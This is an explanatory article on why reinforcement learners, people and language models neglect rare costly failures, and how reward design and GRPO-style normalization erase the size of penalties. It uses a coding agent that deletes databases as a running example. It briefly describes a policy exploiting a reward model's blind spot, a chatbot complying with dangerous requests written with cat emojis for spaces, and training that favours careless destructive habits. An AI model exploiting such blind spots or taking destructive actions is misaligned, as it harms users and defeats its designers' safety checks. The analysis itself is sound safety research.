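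A simple game called Adventure Seeker demonstrates the problem. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each turn equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but going past either edge ends the game. The best policy is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and kept falling off. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures per turn, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

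Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts how likely the agent is to fail within the next few steps. Whenever the agent fails, the program puts the last k states before the failure into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. It trains the fear network on equal numbers from each, and never throws away the danger states, which is affordable because failures are infrequent. The DQN's training target becomes

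reward + estimated value of the best next action − λ × predicted danger of the next state

where λ sets the strength of the fear. The agent now pays for getting close to a failure, and keeps paying long after the failure itself has left the replay buffer.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, when the fear network predicted failure only five moves ahead, it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers set k, the number of moves ahead, to 20. They also tried replaying the stored failures more often, but this did no better than the plain DQN.

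The Atari results are more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe in three games. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate, perhaps because the points they could earn outweighed the lives they lost. If so, the reward gave too little weight to lost lives, which better memory can't fix. In Freeway, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross the road. This was the largest improvement, but it is weak evidence about forgetting, because the plain DQN had not learned to cross in the first place.

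Lipton and colleagues also proved that learning with fear lowers a policy's average reward by at most λ × ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and some optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. If ε is above 0.025, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the most the average reward can fall. The bound also doesn't limit how many failures remain. The method can only teach an agent about failures it has already had, so it would do nothing for the 905 learners that never saw a deletion.

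Algorithms newer than DQN forget too. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three of them to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and Drama, lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after moving on to diagonal spaces. PPO discards its data after every round of updates, so it has no old experience to train on. The third, SAC, had a replay buffer of a million steps and kept the old skill until around step 1,250,000, by which time new data had overwritten about half of the perpendicular parking data.

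Agents that practiced the four kinds of parking in random order learned each about as well as agents that practiced only one, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills. Nolle and colleagues also tried PPO with a standard remedy, a penalty on changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. At best, it reduced the average drop in success on those tasks from 0.90 to 0.76.

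These agents and the DQN both forgot what their recent training data no longer contained. The agents forgot a skill because the researchers changed the task, while the DQN forgot a danger because its own success changed its data. A bigger replay buffer may not fully prevent this. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reports that making a network's activity sparser, which reduces forgetting, substantially improved learning even with large replay buffers.

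### People who learn from experience

People also neglect rare events when they learn about them by trial and error. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered 100 students a series of choices between two options for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid before making a single choice that counted.

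One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

The second group had seen few outcomes. Across all six problems in the study, students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times before choosing, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. This resembles the calculation for the thousand learners, with smaller numbers. Timing also seemed to matter. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event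 is less likely than a common one to have occurred recently, so anyone who relies on recent outcomes will tend to neglect it.

In an earlier experiment, published by Greg Barron and Ido Erev in 2003, people had far more practice. They faced the same choice 400 times, between losing 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, and each choice counted. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports that participants took the gamble 60% of the time. At that rate, an average participant would have lost 32 points about 24 times.

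Researchers disagreed about whether small samples explain the whole effect. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that they explain almost all of it. In prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose when they know the odds, people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar applied the theory to the button-pressers in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment. It fit 27% of their choices using the true odds, but 69% using the frequencies each student had seen, slightly more than the 63% for the students who had read the odds. On this view, students who ignore a loss they have never seen do so because they don't know about it, not because they give it too little weight.

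Researchers can test this by showing people a representative sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, had students draw every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time, with pencil and paper to keep a tally. The students then chose which refilled box to draw from for money. Only 38% chose the box with the rare large prize, compared with 56% of students who had read the odds, although neither group had any sampling error. Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed the 400-choice experiment using only the 11 of 24 people who had met the loss of 32 about as often as they should have. These people took the gamble 67% of the time. In two of the other problems, however, people with representative samples chose significantly better than the full group, so skewed samples explained some of the poor choices there.

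An experiment by Barron and Yechiam is even harder to explain by ignorance. They had 24 students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which are equally bad on average. Everyone saw the same sequence of outcomes for both options, with exactly 15 large losses. The students took the gamble 74% of the time, and 80% in the second half, as if they underestimated the risk of the large loss. But when the researchers asked them during that half how likely the large loss was, their average estimate was 27%, well above the true 15%.

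Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience, as Fox and Hadar had argued. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. But an average gap of 14.8 percentage points remained in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, so it explains less of the gap than Fox and Hadar claimed. The evidence that people give more weight to recent outcomes is less clear, since ten studies found this effect, nine did not, and two found the opposite.

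These experiments count any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a threshold far above one in 10,000. The gap grows as the event gets rarer, at least when one option is safe. It also tends to be larger when every choice has consequences (22.7 points) than when people can sample without consequences (18.7 points), according to Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*.

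Reading the odds made people more cautious about the loss of 32, and a designer who knows the odds can make a learner more cautious in a similar way. The reward can subtract 1 for every task done the fast way instead of 10,000 for each deletion. The average penalty is the same, since 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, but the learner now receives it on every fast task, starting with the first. This requires the designer to know the failure rate in advance and to recognize when a task is being done the fast way.

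### Language models that learn from experience

A language model can also learn from experience without further training, by reading the outcomes of its earlier choices in its prompt. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times and saw the payoffs of both options after each choice.

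In one task, the models chose between a certain 0 and a gamble that won 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, averaging −0.1. Another task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10. The models saw either their past choices as an ordinary conversation or a full list of past outcomes with every new question. The table shows how often each group took the gamble.

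| | Rare loss (average −0.1) | Rare win (average +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini, conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini, full list | 74% | 16% |
| GPT, conversation | 82% | 49% |
| GPT, full list | 90% | 33% |

Choosing the gamble in the first task and refusing it in the second both mean neglecting the rare event. The models neglected it more than people did in six of the eight comparisons, all except the two GPT results for the rare win.

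Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this neglect to recency. They compared each choice with that of a simulated player that always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. On average, the models matched this player in 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and the format, and people matched it in 67%. The player takes the first gamble 90% of the time, because the gamble comes out ahead 90% of the time. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. Seeing the full list of outcomes did not reliably help them, although they could have used it to work out which option had the better average.

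People, by contrast, were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it happened, and then gradually became more sensitive to it again. Horowitz and Plonsky take this as a sign that people were looking for patterns.

Both models date from 2024 and were chosen partly because they were cheap, so these numbers are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Horowitz and Plonsky say that the results will need regular rechecking. The experiment does show that a model can have the failure in the record and still give it the wrong weight.

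### The hot-stove effect

Bad luck can also make a learner too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. It happens because a learner's estimates affect what it tries next. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and eventually corrects the estimate, but one that underestimates an option stops choosing it and never gets the evidence to correct the error.

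If the penalty for a deletion is 100, for example, the fast policy is better by the designer's formula, with an average score of 0.99 against 0.95 for the careful policy. Suppose a learner starts with the fast policy, keeps a running average of its score, and switches permanently to the careful policy if that average falls below 0.95. A first deletion on task n lowers the average to 1 − 100/n, which is below 0.95 whenever n is less than 2,000. About 18% of learners will have a deletion that early. They will abandon the better policy and, because they no longer use it, get no new results that could correct their estimate.

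With a penalty of 10,000, the same mechanism helps the designer. A first deletion brings the average below 0.95 if it happens within the first 200,000 tasks, which it almost certainly will. So a learner with a perfect memory and enough practice ends up with the careful policy after one deletion. The 905 lucky learners would also have learned it if they had trained for long enough and remembered the deletion.

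Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a learner still ends up with a negative bias if it chooses an option less often when it looks worse, rather than giving it up completely. Most learners will underestimate an option's value even if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

The hot-stove effect also complicates the 400-choice experiment, in which people saw only what their chosen button paid. If someone tries a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, gets nothing several times and gives up, they will appear to underweight the rare win. Barron and Ursino raise this as a possible confound. But the effect can't explain why people preferred the gamble with the rare loss, because each loss should have driven them away from it. It also can't explain the results of the 100-choice experiment, where people saw the payoffs of both options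 whichever they chose.

Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. In most runs they settled on one within the first few rounds and never switched, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm called UCB, which gives extra credit to options it has tried less often, learned to prefer the better agent while still occasionally trying the other.

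The same extra credit would eventually get a learner that had wrongly abandoned the fast policy to return to it, by making the learner try it again. Where a failure means a lost database, trying it again is acceptable only in a simulation or on a copy of the data.

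## Where does the size of a penalty get lost in language model training?

Training turns each outcome into a score, then uses that score to change the model's parameters. In language model training, either step can erase the difference between a minor failure and a disastrous one, so a learner can encounter a failure and retain it but still learn too little from it.

### Comparisons record a winner but not a margin

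For qualities that are hard to program, such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgments how to score answers. They then train the language model to score well on it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People find it hard to give answers consistent numbers, so they usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

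probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If people prefer A to B three times in four, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. If they prefer A 99 times in 100, its score is about 4.6 higher. The model estimates how much better an answer is from how consistently people choose it.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how consistently people prefer one text to another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Because the two preferences are about equally consistent, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same value.

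Large gaps are also hard to measure. At a gap of 10, people would pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 20, about once in 485 million. Telling these apart would take far more comparisons than anyone collects, and most datasets compare a given pair of answers only once. A gap of 10,000, the penalty that ranks the careful policy above the fast one, could not be measured this way.

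Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can recover the missing information from choices alone. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. One developer cares mostly about the first prompt and another mostly about the second. Both would label the two comparisons the same way, so any algorithm receives the same data from both and picks the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of this kind don't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

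Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and labelers reported that giving an amount made each pair take roughly 6 to 10% longer. In a small test, the labelers also said which of two whole models they preferred. Training on the amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, a common method that trains directly on people's choices. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each case was weighted by its amount, the new method led by 56.7% to 52.8%, though it did worse on matters of style. A developer worried about severe failures would accept worse style for that gain. But the amounts were hypothetical, the pairs came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and very large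 amounts were rare, so the data provide little evidence about failures thousands of times worse than a typical one.

### Failures that nobody compared

If a failure never appears in the comparisons, the reward model extrapolates its score from other examples. Developers usually check a reward model by its average error on data like its training data, and that average can be very low even when the score for a rare failure is badly wrong.

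In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarizes a 2025 paper, written with Skalse, Abate and three others, on how a reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a harmful policy. Suppose one harmful way of answering makes up a millionth of the data, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. This adds only 0.001 to the average error, but a policy trained to maximize the learned reward may find that way of answering and use it all the time. In Lukas's example, a chatbot has learned to refuse dangerous requests but still complies when it writes its answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, because the reward model was trained on almost no answers like that.

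The paper proves that this can happen whenever some very bad policy relies on answers that the data rarely cover. For any limit on average error that the developer sets in advance, there is a dataset for which some reward model meets the limit and still makes a very bad policy optimal. If the data include every possible answer, a strict enough limit prevents this, but that limit depends on the probability of the rarest answer and is usually too strict to meet. If there are enough separate ways to misbehave, no dataset is safe, because every dataset must leave some of them rare. RLHF normally includes a penalty for straying from the original model, but the researchers found similar failures with such penalties.

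This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, not that training will produce it, and Lukas expects real systems to do better. But it does mean that a low average error is no evidence that the reward model scores a rare disaster correctly.

### One failure among eight attempts

The developer of a coding agent can avoid the learned reward and have a program subtract 10,000 whenever an attempt deletes important data. That number then has to survive the training algorithm. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

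advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the actions in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The change grows with the size of the advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalization.

Suppose that one of G attempts fails and loses a penalty P, while the others all score the same. The failure lowers the group's mean by P/G, so the failed attempt is P × (G − 1)/G below the mean and each of the others is P/G above it. The standard deviation is P × √(G − 1)/G. When the program divides by it, P cancels:

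advantage of the failed attempt = −√(G − 1)

advantage of every other attempt = 1/√(G − 1)

With eight attempts, these are about −2.65 and +0.38 for any penalty.

| Penalty | Distance below the group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.044 | −2.65 |
| 100 | 87.5 | −2.65 |
| 10,000 | 8,750 | −2.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 875,000 | −2.65 |

The 0.05 in the first row is the reward the careful policy loses on each task. Training therefore discourages one careful attempt among seven fast ones as strongly as an attempt that destroys a database.

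This derivation needs only the definition of the advantage, and parts of it have been published. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that in a group of G attempts no advantage can be further from zero than √(G − 1), whatever the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gets 2.47 for eight attempts because it uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, and finds that this value stays the same however small the difference in reward. With two attempts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference. The limit rises slowly with group size, and an advantage of −100 would take 10,001 attempts at a single task.

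For the deletion agent, group normalization can reverse the effect of a well-chosen penalty. Suppose that half of the eight attempts at each task are fast and half are careful. In a group without a deletion, the fast attempts earn 1.00 and the careful ones 0.95, and normalization converts these rewards to advantages of +1 and −1. About one group in 2,500 contains a deletion. If the penalty is large, the fast attempts in that group average −0.38 and the careful ones +0.38. Over all groups, the fast attempts still average about +0.999, so training favors the fast policy even if the penalty is a million. More training doesn't help, because the average update itself favors the wrong policy. The fast policy would have to delete data in about a quarter of its tasks before the average update favored the careful one.

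In real training, the model may still learn to avoid a destructive command that looks different from harmless ones, because that command appears only in attempts with a negative advantage. The calculation applies when the dangerous habit is general and nearly always rewarded, such as not checking first.

Part of the distortion comes from the ordinary groups, where normalization turns a difference of 0.05 into a gap of 2. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in agents that received a small bonus for each step. The bonus could dominate the advantage even when it was a small part of the total reward, for example in groups where every attempt had failed.

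The opposite happens in a group that includes a disaster. With a penalty of 10,000, the 0.05 reward difference between a fast and a careful attempt shrinks to about 0.000015 after normalization, so the group provides almost no information about anything except the failure. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness of GRPO and correct it by limiting the influence of extreme rewards. That makes sense if the extreme reward comes from an error in the scoring program, but if it accurately reports a lost database, the correction further weakens the only signal to avoid that failure.

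Researchers have long discarded the size of rewards to keep training stable. DeepMind's first deep Q-networks for Atari games, from 2013, counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work for games with very different scoring systems, but the agents couldn't distinguish a large reward from a small one.

### Normalizing each objective separately

When a reward has several parts, developers have usually added them up and then applied GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows the effect in the simplest case, with two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the two totals differ, they must be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases, subtracting the mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation gives the worse attempt an advantage of −0.71 and the better one +0.71. The better attempt therefore gets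 the same advantage whether it is ahead on both objectives or only one.

The GDPO method normalizes each reward within the group, then adds the results, each multiplied by any weight the designer has chosen. A final step rescales the sums across the batch of tasks. Before this rescaling, being ahead on one objective now gives ±0.71, and being ahead on both gives ±1.41.

Liu and colleagues also want to distinguish attempts that reach the same total in different ways. This is less clearly an improvement, because a designer who believes in a weighted sum regards those attempts as equally good. One of their examples is also incorrect: they state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three attempts that each total 1, two from the first reward and the third from the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites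 and cancel.

The two methods were compared on three kinds of task. In tool calling, a model had to choose the right software tools, fill in their parameters and follow a required format. In mathematics, it had to solve competition problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). In coding, it had to pass tests, stay within the length limit and avoid writing programs that crash or don't compile.

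| Test | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics exam, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics exam, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Codeforces programming problems, 7-billion-parameter model | Tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
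| | Too long | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| | Faulty programs | 2.5% | 1.8% |

GDPO did better on most measures, but the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two other mathematics tests. On AIME, the models were more accurate before either kind of training, when they could write answers of any length and most of their answers exceeded the length limit.

Other groups have also found gains from normalizing each reward separately. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report better image captions, and in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report an average gain of 2% on questions about images. In *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization but drifted down when the rewards were added before normalization.

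*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four versions of normalizing five rewards separately for a search agent. All four differed from NVIDIA's method, and none did as well as a single combined reward. Verma attributes this to the rewards rising and falling together, so that the separate signals partly canceled. Two of the versions crashed or ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence about the method itself.

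The failures in these tests were answers that were too long, badly formatted or wrong, and a model produces such answers often enough to learn from them. None of the tests included a rare, costly failure.

### An easy objective can win despite its weight

In the mathematics experiments, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length to put correctness first. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on AIME. The model clearly began to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25.

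They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. For GRPO, group normalization is probably part of the cause. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the answers' rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight on length just as it cancels the size of a penalty. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged.

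Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this condition, lowering the weight on length had a more predictable effect.

A designer could reward the deletion agent for speed only when the data survive. An attempt that finished quickly but destroyed the database would then earn nothing, which takes away only the 1 point the task was worth. The designer would still need another way to penalize the other 9,999 points of harm.

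### Putting the size back

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm Dr. GRPO and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 both do this, but to stop a question's difficulty from biasing its influence. The failed attempt then has an advantage of −87.5 for a penalty of 100 and −8,750 for a penalty of 10,000. The deletion agent's average update again favors the careful policy when the penalty is large enough.

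Leaving out the division creates other problems. An advantage of −8,750 outweighs everything else in the batch, and training programs commonly cap the size of the whole update, which shrinks the penalty's signal along with the rest. Ordinary signals also get weaker. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a reduction of nearly a factor of 3 for right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight. When Liu and colleagues left out the division in their tool-calling test, the model never learned the required format, scoring 0% on it, and its accuracy was 29.3%. That test covered only one small model on one task, however, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group* uses undivided advantages throughout.

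*Many Right Answers* examines the compromise of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that each group counts in proportion to how much its rewards vary. In a batch of 4,096 attempts, a single large failure would get an advantage of about −56, much stronger than −2.65, but the size of the penalty would still cancel out.

Normalizing each reward separately doesn't by itself restore differences in severity. If deletions have their own reward channel, a single deletion among eight attempts gets −2.65 in that channel, the same score a single slow attempt gets in the speed channel. If the channels are weighted equally, deleting a database is therefore penalized no more than being slow.

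The weights can make up for this, because GDPO applies them after normalizing. Take the agent that is fast in half of its attempts. In the speed channel, its fast attempts always average +1. In the deletion channel, they average −0.38 in one group out of 2,500 and 0 in the rest. The two balance when the weight on deletions is

1 ÷ (0.0004 × 0.38) ≈ 6,600

With the original reward, the careful policy came out ahead once the penalty reached about 505. The new threshold has a different value and scale, and it shifts with the failure rate and the mix of attempts. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prefer separate normalization because changing one weight then doesn't alter the others through a shared denominator. They acknowledge that this method doesn't exactly preserve the designer's original objective.

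GDPO's final step, rescaling across the batch, can then cancel the effect of even a very large weight. A batch of 512 such groups has about an 81% chance of containing no deletion, in which case the fast attempts average +1. If there is a deletion, a large weight makes the batch's standard deviation large, and after the division the fast attempts average only about −0.02. Across batches, the fast attempts therefore still average above zero, and no weight is large enough to change that for this agent. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without the final step, so a designer can't simply remove it.

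Newer methods adjust the weights automatically. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) measures the share of groups in which each reward gives any signal. That is the relevant quantity for a rare failure, but the paper's experiments use rewards for correctness and length. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reweights objectives by how close they are to saturation. This could be risky for safety, because an agent that avoids deletions in 99.99% of tasks would seem to have mastered the objective, even though the remaining 0.01% may matter more than everything else.

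### Taking safety out of the sum

Separate normalization also lets high task rewards outweigh a violation. Suppose an attempt has a normalized score of +1 on each of three task rewards but is the only one of eight to break a safety rule, which gives it a normalized safety score of −2.65. With equal weights its total is 3 − 2.65 = +0.35, so the update makes the whole attempt more likely, including the violation. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes GDPO more generally as still a form of implicit reward weighting. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots, warns that a fixed penalty can leave high-reward attempts favored even when they exceed the safety limit.

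Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, argue that safety failures "cannot be traded against task progress". They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to talk with simulated dementia patients, who might refuse medication or mistake the caregiver for someone else. Their method, T²-GRPO, scores the outcome of each conversation and any change in the patient's distress or resistance at each turn. A separate language model checks the conversation for dangerous acts, such as giving unsafe permission. If it finds one, the training program replaces the task advantage with −λ, a fixed number that it doesn't normalize.

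| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety. Adding it to GDPO alone slightly lowered care quality, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more conservative policy. In the full method, it caused no measurable loss. The difference between 2.8% and 2.1% means little, because the test covered only 200 scenarios and both the checker used in training and the judge in the final test were language models.

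Song and colleagues write that an attempt with a violation always gets a lower advantage than any clean attempt in its group. This is only guaranteed if λ is greater than 5, because the task advantage adds up five scores that each run from −1 to 1, so a clean attempt can get as little as −5. The veto also treats all violations alike, so the model can't learn from it that one violation is a hundred times worse than another.

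The veto does let the designer control the size of the penalty again. In the caregiver experiments, violations were common enough for a modest penalty to have a large effect. If the deletion agent used the same veto, speed were its only task score, and half of its attempts were fast, λ would have to be about 11,000 before the average update favored the careful policy.

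## How large should the penalty be, and can money set it?

Even when training applies a penalty in full, someone has to choose its size. The deletion agent's penalties of 100, 500 and 10,000 were only illustrations. The designer of a real agent needs a way to set the penalty and a way to notice when it is badly wrong.

### The break-even penalty

The fast policy earns 0.05 more per task than the careful one, and the probability that it deletes important data is higher by 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099. The two policies score the same when the penalty equals

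reward given up by caution ÷ failure probability removed = 0.05 ÷ 0.000099 ≈ 505

Over a million tasks, being careful reduces total reward by 50,000 tasks' worth and prevents 99 deletions, or about 505 tasks' worth of reward for each deletion prevented.

A designer can use this figure without knowing exactly how much harm a deletion does. They only have to judge whether a deletion is worse than losing 505 tasks' worth of work. If their estimates of the harm range from 5,000 to 50,000 tasks' worth, the careful policy is better across the whole range, and there is little point in refining the estimate.

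But the break-even figure is a poor choice for the penalty. Suppose the designer raises the penalty until the agent becomes careful, and stops at 600. An update then raises the fast policy's task reward from 1.00 to 1.05. The break-even penalty is now 0.10 ÷ 0.000099, or about 1,010, so a learner that maximizes the average goes back to the fast policy, although a deletion does as much harm as before. With a penalty equal to the harm, say 10,000, the agent would have stayed careful. It would have switched to the fast policy only if the extra work had become valuable enough to justify the deletions, which is what an owner who accepts averages should want.

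### Testing a reward against doing nothing

A designer can also start from an existing reward, work out its indifference point (one deletion in 10,000 tasks when the penalty is 10,000), and ask whether the people at risk would accept that failure rate.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for research on self-driving cars. They compared three drives. In the first the car arrives, in the second it stays parked, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank them in that order. If the reward ranks them that way too, there is some probability p of arriving at which

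score for staying parked = p × score for arriving + (1 − p) × score for crashing

and the reward favors driving only if the car is more reliable than that.

A reward can rank outcomes in the right order and still penalize failures too little. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 per trip, so this reward favors driving it over leaving it parked. Five arrivals and one crash add up to 0, so driving and staying parked score the same at one crash in six trips.

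Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its training problem, so they usually needed help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten rewards, they could compare a drive that ended in a crash with staying parked, and in seven of those nine the drive scored higher. The table shows three of those seven and, in the last row, one of the two in which the drive did not score higher.

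| Reward published for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CARLA driving simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Driving with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each meter of progress. It subtracts 2 points if the car leaves its lane completely and 0.00002 for a total wreck, so half a kilometer of driving earns far more than the crash at the end takes away. In the third row, the problem is mostly the parked car's score, because the reward subtracts points at every step for not moving at the target speed.

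The two rewards that passed still favor driving even when crashes are very frequent. The one for intersections favors driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or less than once every 0.11 km. The one for driving through crowds favors it as long as the car crashes less than about once per kilometer. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the effect of being legally drunk. Such a driver would crash only about once in 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than that.

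These calculations are rough because the researchers often had to assume a trip length (usually 1 km) and left out the discounting that most of the papers used in training. One of the seven failing rewards was also for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. But even the safest reward was off by a factor of about 2,000, so the calculations could be quite inaccurate without changing the overall result. The CARLA reward's penalty for a crash was about 2 points, and it would have to be about 2 million for the indifference point to match the drunk teenager's crash rate.

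### How tuning makes penalties too small

Probably none of these researchers thought a crash was worth a few hundred meters of progress. Knox and colleagues asked how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights until it drove acceptably.

A driving agent crashes constantly when it starts training. If the penalty for each crash is as large as it should be, the agent learns to stay parked, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, and it may never practice enough to improve. The researcher sees that the car won't move and lowers the penalty until it does. The final penalty therefore reflects how badly the agent drove during tuning, but it stays in the published reward as if it measured how bad a crash is.

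Knox and colleagues recommend basing the true reward on what the outcomes are worth, regardless of the agent's current skill. If the agent needs help learning, the designer can start training with a smaller crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

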